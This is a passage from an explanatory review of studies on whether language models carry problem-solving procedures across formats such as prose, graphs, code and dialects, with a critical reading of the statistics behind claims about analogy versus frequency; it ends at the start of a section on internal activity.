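| Physics, Python | 31.0 | 41.5 | 28.0 | 59.5 |

On maths problems in prose, the model scored about 16 points lower after training on Python than after training on prose. On physics problems in prose, the gap was about 20 points. Transfer from prose to Python appeared stronger, but much of the accuracy on Python problems probably had nothing to do with the particular problems the model practised. A model trained on maths prose solved 46.0% of the physics problems in Python, nearly as many as one trained on physics prose. The results don't include the untrained model's scores, so we can't tell how much any of the training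 helped or hurt.

The study does not show whether these models learned nothing that applies to prose or learned a suitable procedure and failed to use it. A hint like the one Gick and Holyoak gave their students could help settle this. For example, the prompt could tell a graph-trained model that the answer is the length of the longest path.

### Graphs first, prose second

The next experiment split the training into two stages. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO on graphs for 40 steps and then on prose for another 40. Lin and colleagues compared this with several alternatives, but not all of them had the same amount of training:

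| Training | Total steps | Steps on prose | Prose test, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, then prose | 80 | 40 | 78.2 |
| Prose only | 80 | 80 | 69.8 |
| Prose only | 40 | 40 | 53.8 |
| Prose, then graph | 80 | 40 | 43.1 |
| Graph and prose interleaved | 40 | about 20, if evenly mixed | 38.2 |
| Code, then prose | 80 | 40 | 38.2 |

The top two rows can be compared fairly because both models trained for 80 steps. The two-stage model solved 19 more of the 225 problems even though it trained half as much on prose, and the difference is statistically significant. It also matched GPT-4o, which scored 78.2% without any extra training.

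McNemar's test allows for chance in the choice of test problems but not in training, and Lin and colleagues report only one score per condition. This is a concern because, after 40 steps on prose, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 47.1% of the problems, fewer than the 53.8% that the smaller model solved after the same training. A second run of each condition might have changed the 8.4-point gap considerably. When Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the two-stage version scored 63.1% on prose and the prose-only version 61.3%, a difference of four problems.

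A larger effect appeared between graphs and code. The small Qwen model scored 37.3% on code after 80 steps of training on code, but 78.7% after 40 steps on graphs and 40 on code. This 41-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also easier to explain by surface similarity, because both formats list nodes and the nodes that follow them.

Training on code first lowered the score on prose. The model that trained on code and then prose scored about 16 points lower than the model with 40 steps on prose only, even though both had the same amount of prose training. This fits poorly with the idea that the model learns an abstract procedure from any isomorphic problem, since the code prompt spells the procedure out. Lin and colleagues point out that the code training itself went badly. After 40 steps, the model solved only 33.8% of the code problems, so it had little to carry over. That can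 explain why code did not help, but not why it lowered the score. In their summary for lay readers, Lin and colleagues nevertheless recommend training "on code or graphs" first, although only graphs helped with schedules.

In maths and physics, training on code first was at least harmless. After 20 steps on Python and then 20 on prose, the model solved 43.5% of maths problems in prose, compared with 38.5% after 40 steps on prose alone. In physics, the corresponding scores were 55.0% and 55.5%. The maths model trained in two stages also did better on physics problems than the one trained only on prose, scoring 23.0% against 13.5%. But 40 steps on maths prose gave a slightly lower score than 20 steps, so differences of a few points mean little here.

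Training on prose first, the reverse order, also confounds the effect of order with forgetting. A model that finishes on graphs has gone 40 steps without seeing prose, and may have forgotten how to read it or how to give the answer it requires. Its accuracy fell below what 40 steps of prose alone achieve, so the graph stage apparently damaged something the model had learned. A fair test of order would also compare the two models on graphs, where the model that trained on graphs first would be at a disadvantage.

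### The same problems in a dialect

Lin and colleagues also tested the models on the prose problems in African American Vernacular English, which none of the training had used. The steps, durations and constraints stayed the same.

| Model and training | Prose, % right | Dialect, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, graph then prose | 78.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, prose only, 80 steps | 69.8 | 50.7 |
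| Qwen 1.5B, prose then graph | 43.1 | 16.9 |
| Olmo 7B, graph then prose | 63.1 | 56.9 |
| Olmo 7B, prose only, 80 steps | 61.3 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 78.2 | 72.4 |

Lin and colleagues take the two-stage model's lead on the dialect as support for the view that it learned a procedure rather than surface cues. The Qwen results don't support this view. The lead of 6.6 points is not statistically significant, and both versions kept about 73% of their prose accuracy when the dialect changed. The two-stage model was better at schedules in general but no less sensitive to the wording. The Olmo result is stronger evidence because the two-stage model kept 90% of its accuracy, compared with 70% for the prose-only model, and the difference on the dialect is significant.

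### What the models wrote

The written solutions help show what changed. In one problem, the steps of a first fishing trip are to drive to a shop (10 minutes), compare rods (30), buy a rod (5), buy bait (5), drive to a lake (20) and rent a boat (15). With unlimited helpers, one person can buy the rod while another buys the bait, so the answer is 80 minutes. The small Qwen model that had trained only on graphs, where it had learned to look for the longest path, copied out all the ordering constraints but then added the six durations and answered 85. It made the same mistake on a problem about buying headphones, where it answered 44 minutes instead of 34.

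The model trained on prose did trace a path. In a problem about mowing the lawn, someone gets the mower out (5 minutes), checks the petrol (5) and the parts (15) at the same time, starts the engine (5) and mows (60). The model wrote that it needed the critical path, but it added up only the path through the petrol check and got 75. The two-stage model worked out both paths, compared the totals of 75 and 85, and correctly answered 85.

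A model can compare paths correctly and still give the wrong answer if it miscalculates their length. In a problem about collecting bacteria samples, the two-stage model correctly found that two paths were equally long, but gave their length as 55 minutes 30 seconds instead of 37 minutes 35 seconds. Lin and colleagues describe this as a mistake in converting units, but the model also left out a two-minute step and added up the minutes wrongly.

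These solutions fit structure mapping fairly well. The two-stage model treats "must precede" in a story as a link in a graph, and uses the search it practised on adjacency lists to solve the prose problem. It writes that it needs "the longest path", a phrase that appears in the graph prompt but not in the prose prompt. However, Lin and colleagues chose these examples for illustration and did not count how often each kind of solution occurred. It would be useful to count the solutions that list more than one path and test whether their share accounts for the difference in accuracy.

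### A shared procedure or a habit of checking

The graph stage may have taught something more general than a procedure for schedules. It may have taught the model to keep looking after it finds one candidate and to compare that candidate with others, which helps on many kinds of problem. The lawn example fits this explanation equally well, because the prose-only model's mistake was to stop too early.

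Training on unrelated puzzles can have this kind of effect. In *Warm Up Before You Train*, Shrestha, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on another model's long solutions to Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. The puzzles contain no mathematics or programming, but the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 43.8% to 54.0% on competition mathematics and from 32.5% to 47.8% on programming problems. Training on short solutions to the same puzzles, without the reflection and checking, lowered accuracy on mathematics to 11%. The benefit apparently came from the approach to problem-solving in the long solutions.

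The warmed-up model also finished ahead after reinforcement learning on 100 mathematics problems, with 64.5% against about 58% for the model without the warm-up, although it gained less from the reinforcement learning (about 10 points, against 14). The warm-up helped straight away, whereas in Lin and colleagues' study the graph stage had no visible effect on prose until the model practised prose, which it then learned faster. That delay is easier to explain if the model had a procedure that it could not yet connect to stories. The middle position from the first section predicts such a delay, because it holds that the model shares a procedure across formats but has to learn to read each one.

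The failure of the code stage is also weak evidence against a general habit, since tracing a function takes patience too. It is weak because the model learned so little from code.

Lin and colleagues did not run the obvious control, an unrelated first stage. Forty steps of training on logic puzzles, or on graphs with a different question such as finding the path with the fewest links, would show how much of the gain depends on practising longest paths. An easier check would be to tell the prose-only model to list every path and compare them. If this closed most of the gap, the graph stage would mainly have taught the model to use a method it could already carry out.

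### Why mixing the formats did not help

The poor result for interleaving is surprising given how people draw analogies. They often find the structure two examples share by comparing them side by side, and a mixture of graphs and prose might seem to allow the same comparison. Lin and colleagues suggest that the two tasks interfered with each other.

However, the interleaved model trained for 40 steps, half as many as the two-stage model. If the mixture was even, only about 20 steps' worth of that training was on prose. Its 38.2% should be compared with the score of a model trained on prose for 20 steps, or the experiment should be repeated with 80 interleaved steps. Lin and colleagues don't report either result. The interleaved model also didn't compare formats side by side, since each prompt contained one problem in one format, without indicating that a graph and a story described the same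 schedule.

Under other conditions, mixing formats can help rather than interfere. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GLM4-9B on all four of their question forms, the share of test questions it got right in every form rose from 12.08% to 19.61%. Extra training on multiple-choice questions alone left that share largely unchanged. Rewriting only about 30% of the training questions in all four forms often brought most of the gain. The training covered every format in the test, so these results do not show transfer to a new format.

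### From one programming language to another

Programming languages offer a more natural test, since a programmer who can write a binary search in Python can usually write one in Ruby after learning the syntax. In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning on competition problems in one language and tested it in Go, PHP and Ruby. Training in the target language steadily improved the results. Training in another language, averaged over ten languages, helped little and sometimes made the model worse. Even at best, the model solved fewer than one in ten problems in these three languages on a single try, so it was working near the limit of its ability.

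Wu and colleagues then changed the supervised fine-tuning that came before the reinforcement learning. They arranged 142,000 solutions to 3,111 programming questions in three ways. They trained one model on solutions in a single language and another on solutions in eight languages, with each question solved in only one. They trained the third on the same eight languages with every question solved in all of them, so its data contained equivalent programs. None of the three sets included Go, PHP or Ruby.

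After reinforcement learning in C++ or Python, the model that had trained on equivalent programs in eight languages transferred best to the unseen languages. The model trained on eight languages without equivalent programs did better than the single-language model in some cases. The two eight-language models had trained on the same number of questions and solutions, so the amount and variety of code can't explain the difference between them. Training on solutions to the same problem in several languages is what helped. Wu and colleagues also report that equivalent programs produced more similar internal activity in the model trained on such programs.

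In this task the problem is always in ordinary prose, and only the programming language of the answer changes. A model might therefore understand a problem but fail because it writes Ruby poorly. Wu and colleagues included a second task, in which the model reads a program and judges whether it is correct. Earlier training on equivalent programs again gave the best transfer, so the benefit extends to reading a format as well as writing it.

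In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained models on the source code of Python functions, then asked them word problems about what the functions would return, without showing the code again. The training data included worked examples for some functions, but only the code for the functions in the test. The models could partly carry out the tested functions, though less reliably than when the code was in the prompt. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training on one piece of source code was as effective as training on up to 100 worked examples.

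This worked best when training had two stages, so that the model could learn how code relates to behaviour separately from learning new functions. Mixing everything together was less effective, as in Lin and colleagues' study. Code also taught the models a procedure better than a prose description did. The failure of Lin and colleagues' models to get from code to prose schedules is therefore not a general inability to use code for word problems. The models in both of these studies had examples that linked the formats, but Lin and colleagues' models did not.

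### When a new format is already readable

Transfer between human languages is much stronger. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on computer-generated reasoning tasks, using one language at a time. On average, training in English raised accuracy by 25.9 points in English and by 20.5 points in Chinese. The Chinese gain was about three quarters of the 27.5 points gained by training in Chinese. In Swahili, training in English raised accuracy by 17.3 points, only about half of the 32.2 points gained by training in Swahili.

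In these runs, the models earned a reward for reasoning in English whatever the language of the problem, and about 90% of their solutions in unpractised languages were in English. A model that reads a Chinese problem and then works in English needs the same solving steps as for an English problem. Only the reading differs, and the models read Chinese far better than Swahili. The tasks probably also share many numbers and symbols across languages, because Dobler and colleagues left out tasks with a lot of English text. Certain combinations of model and training language also caused large losses in other languages, which the average hides.

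It is hard to measure how much a model needs to know about a format beforehand when its training data is unknown. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch. Each of their arithmetic problems starts as a graph of quantities that depend on one another. A template then turns the graph into a story, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, so two problems can have the same graph but share hardly any words.

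Zhang, Neubig and Yue first trained models on problems with up to 20 operations in one setting and only two operations in another, varying the share of training that came from the second setting. They then used reinforcement learning on both settings equally, at all levels of difficulty. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts got every step right. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the early training, the models failed to learn it. When it made up 1%, the models learned to solve even its problems with 20 operations.

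Both frequency and structure matter here. The models needed some exposure to the new wording, but that exposure could be small and limited to easy problems. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until a model gets some answers right, which may be why a model that couldn't read the second setting never began to improve. The procedure may not have come entirely from the first setting, because the reinforcement learning also included hard problems in the second.

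Everyday tasks rarely match a graph problem so exactly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment*, trained two models to find shortest paths and determine whether two points are connected, then tested them on tasks with a hidden graph, such as questions that require linking several facts. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the graph problems from 36.0% to at least 95.0%, but barely changed its score of 70.2% on StrategyQA, a set of such questions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 56.2% to over 70% at checking plans for stacking blocks, but fell from 55.4% to 33.6% or lower on Proscript, a test of how the steps of everyday activities fit together. These tasks are not isomorphic to the training problems, so the mixed results are weaker evidence about a shared procedure than Lin and colleagues' results.

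### Larger models

In controlled studies, the gap between formats shows little sign of closing as models grow, at least at the sizes tested. Lin and colleagues saw no clear trend up to 8 billion parameters. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, taught models the names of invented people from either photographs or written descriptions and tested them on both. Among versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the larger ones were more accurate, but about the same share of what they learned carried over from one medium to the other. Remembering a name is much simpler than applying a procedure, however, so this result may not extend to procedures.

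All of these models are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, and we can infer little about the stronger models from their failures. Larger models already did reasonably well on the schedules, so Lin and colleagues did not train them. GPT-4o, released in 2024, solved more than three quarters of the prose problems with no extra training. Repeating the experiment with a current model would require much harder schedules and a format that was not in the model's training data.

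## Close structural matches or many related examples

Average scores, like those from the training experiments, show how many problems a model solves but not which ones. Some researchers have therefore tried to predict success item by item. They measure how closely each new item resembles what the model has learned and how much similar material there is, then check which measure better predicts the model's answers. They call the process analogy if a few close matches matter most, and frequency if the amount of similar material matters most. Lin and colleagues took this idea from a study of English word formation and applied it to their schedules.

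### Invented adjectives

English commonly turns adjectives into nouns by adding -ity, as in "availability", or -ness, as in "selfishness". Adjectives in -able usually take -ity and those in -ish take -ness, but those in -ive and -ous vary. For *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) made up 50 adjectives with each of these four endings, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous". Neither these adjectives nor their -ity and -ness forms occur in the Pile, GPT-J's training data.

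The researchers compared GPT-J's choices with those of two much simpler programs, which had learned from the adjectives and nouns in the Pile. One of them, the Minimal Generalization Learner, infers rules such as "after -tive, add -ity" and applies the most reliable rule that fits the new word. The other, the Generalized Context Model, has no rules. It stores every example (an "exemplar") and compares the new word with all of them:

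support for -ness = sum of (similarity to the new word × weight) over all stored adjectives that take -ness

The program calculates the support for -ity in the same way and chooses the ending with more support. Similarity here means similarity in sound. One version of the program gives every stored noun a weight of 1, and the other weights each noun by the number of times it occurs in the Pile. The rule program also has a version that counts each word once and a version that counts every occurrence.

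The table gives the percentage of invented adjectives for which each program chose the same ending as GPT-J, averaged over 12 ways of prompting GPT-J:

| Adjective ending | Different nouns in the Pile, -ity / -ness | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Exemplars, each word once | Exemplars, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 / 1,034 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
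| -ish | 0 / 1,502 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 4,508 / 2,438 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 1,372 / 2,450 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

All four programs always choose -ity after -able and -ness after -ish, so the regular endings can't show which program is most like GPT-J. In other tests too, a model that behaves as if it followed a rule may not have one. On the variable endings, the exemplar program that counts every occurrence agrees best with GPT-J. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy with stored examples.

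The lead is small, however. On adjectives in -ous, it is 70.3% against 65.7%, or about two words in 50. On adjectives in -ive, the lead over the better rule program is about one word and is not statistically significant. Using 12 prompts makes GPT-J's choices less noisy but doesn't add words to the test. The best program also disagrees with GPT-J on about three words in ten, compared with five in ten for a coin toss.

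### Frequency inside the winning program

The exemplar program agrees with GPT-J best when it counts every occurrence of a word, matching it on an average of 69.6% of the -ive and -ous words. If it counts each word only once, agreement drops to 61.6%, the lowest of the four results. The rule program averages 65.8% when it counts each word once and 63.8% when it counts every occurrence. Neither similarity to stored examples nor frequency is therefore enough on its own to beat the rules.

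The invented word "pepulative" shows how the two work together. For adjectives ending in -lative, the Pile has 88 nouns in -ity and 27 in -ness, so the exemplar program chooses "pepulativity" when it counts each noun once. But "manipulative" is a particularly close match, and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". When the program counts every occurrence, it therefore chooses "pepulativeness", as does GPT-J. Both rule programs choose -ity.

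This greatly weakens the opposition between analogy and frequency. The study compares analogy with a set of rules, and frequency is part of the analogical account. A frequent close match counts for more than a rare one, and many distant matches can outweigh a few close ones.

Hofmann and colleagues also use the word "analogy" differently from Gentner. The exemplar program compares how adjectives sound, which is a surface similarity. Structure mapping would disregard the sound and keep the relation between an adjective and its noun, but that relation is the same whether the noun ends in -ity or -ness. In the terms of the first section, the result they describe as evidence for analogy is therefore evidence that surface similarity and frequency jointly influence GPT-J's choices. This is hardly surprising, because the two endings have the same meaning and there is no deeper structure to find.

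### Frequent words and stored words

A model could still use rules for the regular endings and examples for the variable ones. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues took real adjectives from ten classes and selected those for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile. They then measured how much higher a probability GPT-J gave that noun than the missing one. They argued that if a rule produces "selfishness" anew each time, the word's frequency in training shouldn't affect this difference.

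In every class and with every prompt, GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occur over 100 times than about nouns that occur ten times or fewer. This frequency effect was smallest where nearly all similar adjectives take the same ending and largest where the two endings compete. The degree of competition within a class accounted for 75% of the variance in the size of the effect. An exemplar account predicts this pattern, because a word's own frequency should matter little when similar words all take the same ending.

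Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of the classes by rule. Their result shows that GPT-J has stored information about individual nouns, even regular ones, but the model could also have a rule. A model that adds -ness after -ish by rule and has also stored "selfishness" would be more confident about "selfishness" than about a rare word. GPT-4 seems to have combined a procedure with memory in this way when it decoded ciphers. The evidence counts against the stricter theory that a speaker who has learned a rule stores none of its results.

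Twenty-two native speakers judged the same invented adjectives, and the exemplar program that counts each word once matched their judgments best. It agreed with the majority on 76% of the -ive words and 64% of the -ous words, compared with 63.2% and 50.3% for GPT-J and 44% and 40% for GPT-4. The researchers think that people ignore how often they have met each word when they judge new ones, and that the models can't do this.

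But the people hardly agreed with each other on these words. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the same study gives 0.90 for -ish, but 0.10 for -ive and 0.05 for -ous. Each word had 11 judgments, so the majority choice for many of the variable words was probably close to arbitrary. In the same preprint, the best exemplar program agreed with GPT-4 on 80% of the -ous words but only 50% of the -ive words, which is no better than guessing.

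Another comparison used real words that are rare in the Pile. People find a word like "precancellation" fairly familiar because they know its parts, but GPT-J showed no such advantage for words with recognisable parts. Hofmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't break words down as people do. However, they measured "familiarity" by the probability the model gave each word, and training makes those probabilities follow frequency. The model could identify every part of "precancellation" and still correctly give the word a very low probability.

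More examples of a pattern don't always help with new words, either. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compared models trained on different proportions of verbs with a certain irregular pattern. Raising the proportion from 10% to 90% improved results on real verbs, but accuracy on the stems of 15 invented verbs fell from 43–49% to 32–42%, depending on the model. However, *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* found that models handled invented words better in languages with more speakers. Those languages presumably also have more training text, so the amount of text may well have mattered there.

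### A memoriser that seems to learn classes first

Both of Hofmann and colleagues' arguments infer a mechanism from a pattern of behaviour. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show how easily such an inference can be wrong. They re-examined Jian and Manning's study of how GPT-2, a small model, learned verbs during training. GPT-2 began to distinguish verbs like "give" and "sell" from verbs like "go" and "walk" about 50 training steps before it began to distinguish verbs within each class. A simple program that only counted words learned these distinctions in the opposite order. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 learns abstract classes first.

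Houghton and Kapatsinski built programs that can't learn classes at all, because they estimate each verb's behaviour from that verb's own examples. One of them estimates how likely a word is to follow a verb like this:

probability = (times the word followed the verb + k) / (all words seen after the verb + k × V)

V is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000 words, and a larger k shifts more probability to words the program hasn't seen in that context. Suppose it has seen ten words after "give", one of which was "money". With k = 0.01, it gives "money" a probability of about 5%, roughly 100 times that of a word it has never seen after "give". With k = 1, "money" gets only 0.2%, twice the probability of an unseen word.

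The sets of simulations differed only in k, which controls how strongly the program reacts to single examples. When k was 0.1 or below, differences between individual verbs appeared first in about 98% of simulations or more. When k was 1, differences between classes appeared first in 70%, differences between individual verbs appeared first in 17%, and the rest were ties or had no clear result.

The reversal comes from how Jian and Manning detected the two kinds of difference. The test for a class only requires verbs from different classes to be consistently further apart than verbs from the same class, however small the distances are. The test for differences within a class requires the distances between its verbs to reach a fixed size. A cautious program keeps all distances small for a long time, so it passes the first test before the second.

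The same caution applies to evidence for exemplars. GPT-J's choices agree with those of a program that stores examples, but a quite different mechanism could make the same choices. Houghton and Kapatsinski go further and question whether the distinction between examples and abstractions makes sense for neural networks. A network that learns how people use "give" also learns what "give" has in common with "sell", and it stores both in the same weights. If so, the question of which one a model keeps may have no clear answer. Researchers can still ask which features of a new problem predict success, as Lin and colleagues did with their schedules.

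### A score for how alike two schedules are

Lin and colleagues needed a measure that ignores whether a schedule is in prose, a graph or code. They therefore computed analogical strength from the underlying graph of steps, links and durations:

strength = α × (similarity of steps + similarity of durations) + (1 − α) × similarity of links

Steps and durations are single items, while links are relations. In keeping with Gentner's preference for connected relations, Lin and colleagues require α to be below 0.5 and set it to 0.4. Taken literally, though, this formula doesn't do what they intend. If each similarity runs from 0 to 1, the two single-item terms can add up to 0.8, while the links contribute at most 0.6. A simpler version in a footnote avoids the problem by treating steps and their durations together:

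strength = 0.4 × (shared durations / all durations) + 0.6 × (shared links / all links)

To compare the links, the full method uses a Weisfeiler-Lehman comparison, which describes each step by its surroundings and ignores its name. Lin and colleagues ran it for three rounds. In a simple version, every step starts with the same label. The first round relabels each step by how many steps directly follow it. In the salad problem, START gets a 2, the two preparations and the serving each get a 1, and END gets a 0. The second round adds the labels of the steps that follow. Now the serving differs from the preparations, because it leads to a 0 and they lead to a 1. The two preparations keep identical labels because they occupy the same position. If the steps formed a single chain, START would get a 1 in the first round, so that graph would already differ from the salad graph. Two graphs are similar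 if they share many labels.

The footnote formula is easier to work by hand. The original salad takes 30 minutes, the dressing 10 and the serving 5, and its links are 1→3 and 2→3, leaving out START and END. Suppose that in another schedule the dressing takes 15 minutes. The two schedules share the durations 30 and 5 out of four different ones (30, 15, 10 and 5), and they share both links, so the score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. If the durations stay the same but the steps form a chain, 1→2→3, the schedules share one link out of three, and the score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6. The last two rows of the table apply the formula to less convenient cases:

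| Schedule compared with the original salad | Shared durations | Shared links | Score | Correct answer, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing takes 15 minutes | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.8 | 35 |
| Same durations, steps in a chain | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.6 | 45 |
| Every step takes one minute longer | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 0.6 | 37 |
| Salad takes 10 minutes, dressing 5, serving 30 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1.0 | 40 |

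A person would probably see the third schedule as almost the same problem as the original, but it scores no higher than the chain. (The full method compares histograms of durations, which would help if the histograms group similar values.) The fourth gets a perfect score even though the durations now belong to different steps. Structure mapping depends on which steps take longer than others, and this formula doesn't measure that. It rewards identical numbers, so up to 0.4 of a score meant for structure comes from surface similarity.

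### Two predictors from one list

Lin and colleagues took the training problems that a model could solve after training and scored each against every test problem. They ranked the matches for each test problem and derived two predictors from the ranking. The analogy predictor is the score of the k-th closest match, with k from 1 to 10. The frequency predictor is the number of matches that score above a threshold, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. They then correlated each predictor with whether the model solved the test problem.

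One test problem might have a single perfect match and nothing else above 0.5, while another has no match above 0.7 but 200 that score 0.6. The model should do better on the first problem if the closeness of matches matters most, and on the second if their number does. With k = 1, the analogy predictor favours the first problem. But with k = 9, it agrees with the frequency predictor in favouring the second, whose ninth match scores 0.6.

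The predictors overlap because they are based on the same list of matches. The ninth-best match scores above 0.6 exactly when at least nine matches do. As k grows, the analogy predictor depends more on the number of good matches.

These are the best correlations for the small Qwen model after GRPO training, with the k or threshold that produced each:

| Trained on | Tested on | Closeness of k-th match | Number of matches above threshold |
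|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Prose | 0.242 (k = 3) | 0.176 (0.6) |
| Prose | Graph | 0.148 (k = 2) | 0.124 (0.5) |
| Graph | Graph | 0.291 (k = 10) | 0.188 (0.4) |
| Graph | Prose | none significant | none significant |
| Graph, then prose | Prose | 0.265 (k = 9) | 0.245 (0.4) |
| Graph, then prose | Graph | 0.297 (k = 9) | 0.273 (0.4) |

Closeness has the higher correlation in every row with a result. Lin and colleagues conclude that successful generalisation is a form of analogy, that structural similarity predicts it better than frequency does, and that training on graphs and then prose encourages it.

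### How much the difference can bear

All of these correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.265 means that closeness accounts for about 7% of the variance in success on prose, compared with 6% for the number of matches. A test problem whose ninth match is one standard deviation closer than average has about an 11 percentage point better chance of success, and one with a standard deviation more matches than average has a 10 point better chance. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are moderate and that wording, chance and other factors also affect success.

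With 225 test problems, even the individual correlations are imprecise. The usual method converts a correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

whose standard error is 1/√(225 − 3) = 0.067. For r = 0.265, z is 0.271, and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 0.140 to 0.403. Converted back, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.14 to 0.38, which comfortably includes 0.245.

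The two predictors could differ even though their intervals overlap. Both apply to the same test problems, so comparing them directly is more sensitive than checking for overlap. How much more sensitive depends on the correlation between the predictors, which Lin and colleagues don't report. If that correlation is 0.8, the difference between 0.265 and 0.245 is about half a standard error. Detecting a true difference of that size four times out of five would take roughly 7,000 test problems. With 225, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.12 or more.

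The clearest difference is in the graph-trained model's results on graphs, where the correlation is 0.291 for analogy and 0.188 for frequency. That difference would be about two and a half standard errors if the predictors correlate at 0.8, but little more than one if they are unrelated. So the best evidence that closeness matters more comes from a model tested in the format it was trained on. The evidence on transfer from prose to graphs is much weaker. Lin and colleagues describe all the correlations in their summary as statistically significant, but the appendix gives p = 0.064 for the frequency result of 0.124. The analogy result of 0.148 has p = 0.027, which is weak evidence because it is the best of ten attempts.

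Choosing the best k and threshold after seeing the results also affects the comparison. After the two-stage training, closeness has a higher correlation than the best count on prose at k = 9, but for every k from 1 to 8 its correlation is between 0.196 and 0.230, below the count's 0.245. If Lin and colleagues had decided in advance to use the single closest match, which is the most natural reading of the analogy hypothesis, frequency would have had a slightly higher correlation than closeness, both on prose (0.245 to 0.230) and on the same model's graph test (0.273 to 0.242).

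On that graph test, the correlation for closeness jumps from 0.219 at k = 8 to 0.297 at k = 9. The eighth and ninth matches should be about equally good for most problems, so the jump may come from a few unusual problems.

Some evidence still favors closeness. On prose after the two-stage training, closeness predicts success significantly at every k from 1 to 9, while the count of matches does so only at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5. But the comparison may put the count at a disadvantage, because the count can range from zero to more than a thousand and an ordinary correlation assumes that each extra match helps equally. If the tenth match helps more than the thousandth, the logarithm of the count would be a fairer predictor. Researchers could use half of the test problems to choose k, the threshold and whether to take the logarithm, then compare the predictors on the other half.

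In several conditions, the count has exactly the same correlation at thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. This would happen if hardly any pair of schedules scored between 0.7 and 0.9, but the footnote formula readily gives scores in that range, such as the 0.8 for the salad with the slower dressing. The score that Lin and colleagues used may therefore behave rather differently from its simplified description.

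### Easy problems have closer matches

A more basic problem is that simple schedules are easier both to solve and to match to a training example. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the number of steps and links grows. A three-step schedule can have only a few different graphs, so a training set of more than 1,300 schedules will contain many with the same graph. A long schedule with several branches may have no close match. The analysis also includes only training problems that the model could solve, which makes the problem worse because these will tend to be simple.

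Size could then produce the correlation by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the size of a schedule correlates at −0.6 with the closeness of its matches and at −0.4 with success. The correlation between closeness and success that remains for schedules of equal size is

(0.265 − 0.6 × 0.4) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.4²)) = 0.025 / 0.73 = 0.03.

Almost nothing would be left. The true numbers may be much more favourable to Lin and colleagues, but they don't report a correlation that controls for size. The same problem affects the frequency predictor, since simple schedules also have more matches.

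Difficulty also complicates another of Lin and colleagues' results. They compared which problems the two-stage model solved in prose with which problems the single-format models solved in their own formats. The correlation was 0.526 with the graph-trained model and 0.353 with the prose-trained one. This gap is much larger than the one between the two predictors and is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also striking that the two-stage model's success in prose follows the graph-trained model's success on graphs more closely than the prose-trained model's success in prose. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph stage taught procedures that the model later used for prose.

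However, part of the gap may come from differences in accuracy, which limit how high the correlation can be. If the prose-trained model is the one that trained for 40 steps and solved 53.8% of the problems, its correlation with the two-stage model, which solved 78.2%, could not exceed 0.57. A graph-trained model whose accuracy was closer to 78.2% would have a higher maximum correlation. Comparing the models on problems of equal difficulty would again give a clearer answer.

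### Both predictors measure structure

Even decisive evidence for closeness would leave the main question open. Lin and colleagues state in a footnote that their analysis does not contrast structural similarity with surface similarity. Both predictors use the same score, so both assume that the model responds to the graph behind a schedule. The version of the frequency hypothesis that this comparison counts against is compatible with a shared procedure, as the first section explained.

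The two-stage results also provide little evidence about transfer between formats, because that model was trained on both graphs and prose. Only the models trained on a single format can show transfer in this analysis. The prose-trained model's correlations on graphs are weak (0.148 and 0.124), and the graph-trained model shows none on prose, where there was little transfer to explain.

The score also can't explain why a model solves a schedule presented as a graph but fails on the same schedule written as prose. It ignores format by design, so both versions get the same score against any training problem. Researchers would need a predictor that changes with the format, such as how much wording and notation a test problem shares with the problems the model has learned.

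## What a model's internal activity shows

A model that fails on the same problems in prose and in code may have one procedure for both formats, or two procedures with the same weakness. Researchers can't tell which from its answers alone. With an open model, they can also record every number it computes and change those numbers while it runs.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Attention heads move information between tokens, so the vector for "serving" can include information about "salad". Neurons then transform each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector of the prompt's last token.

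### Three methods

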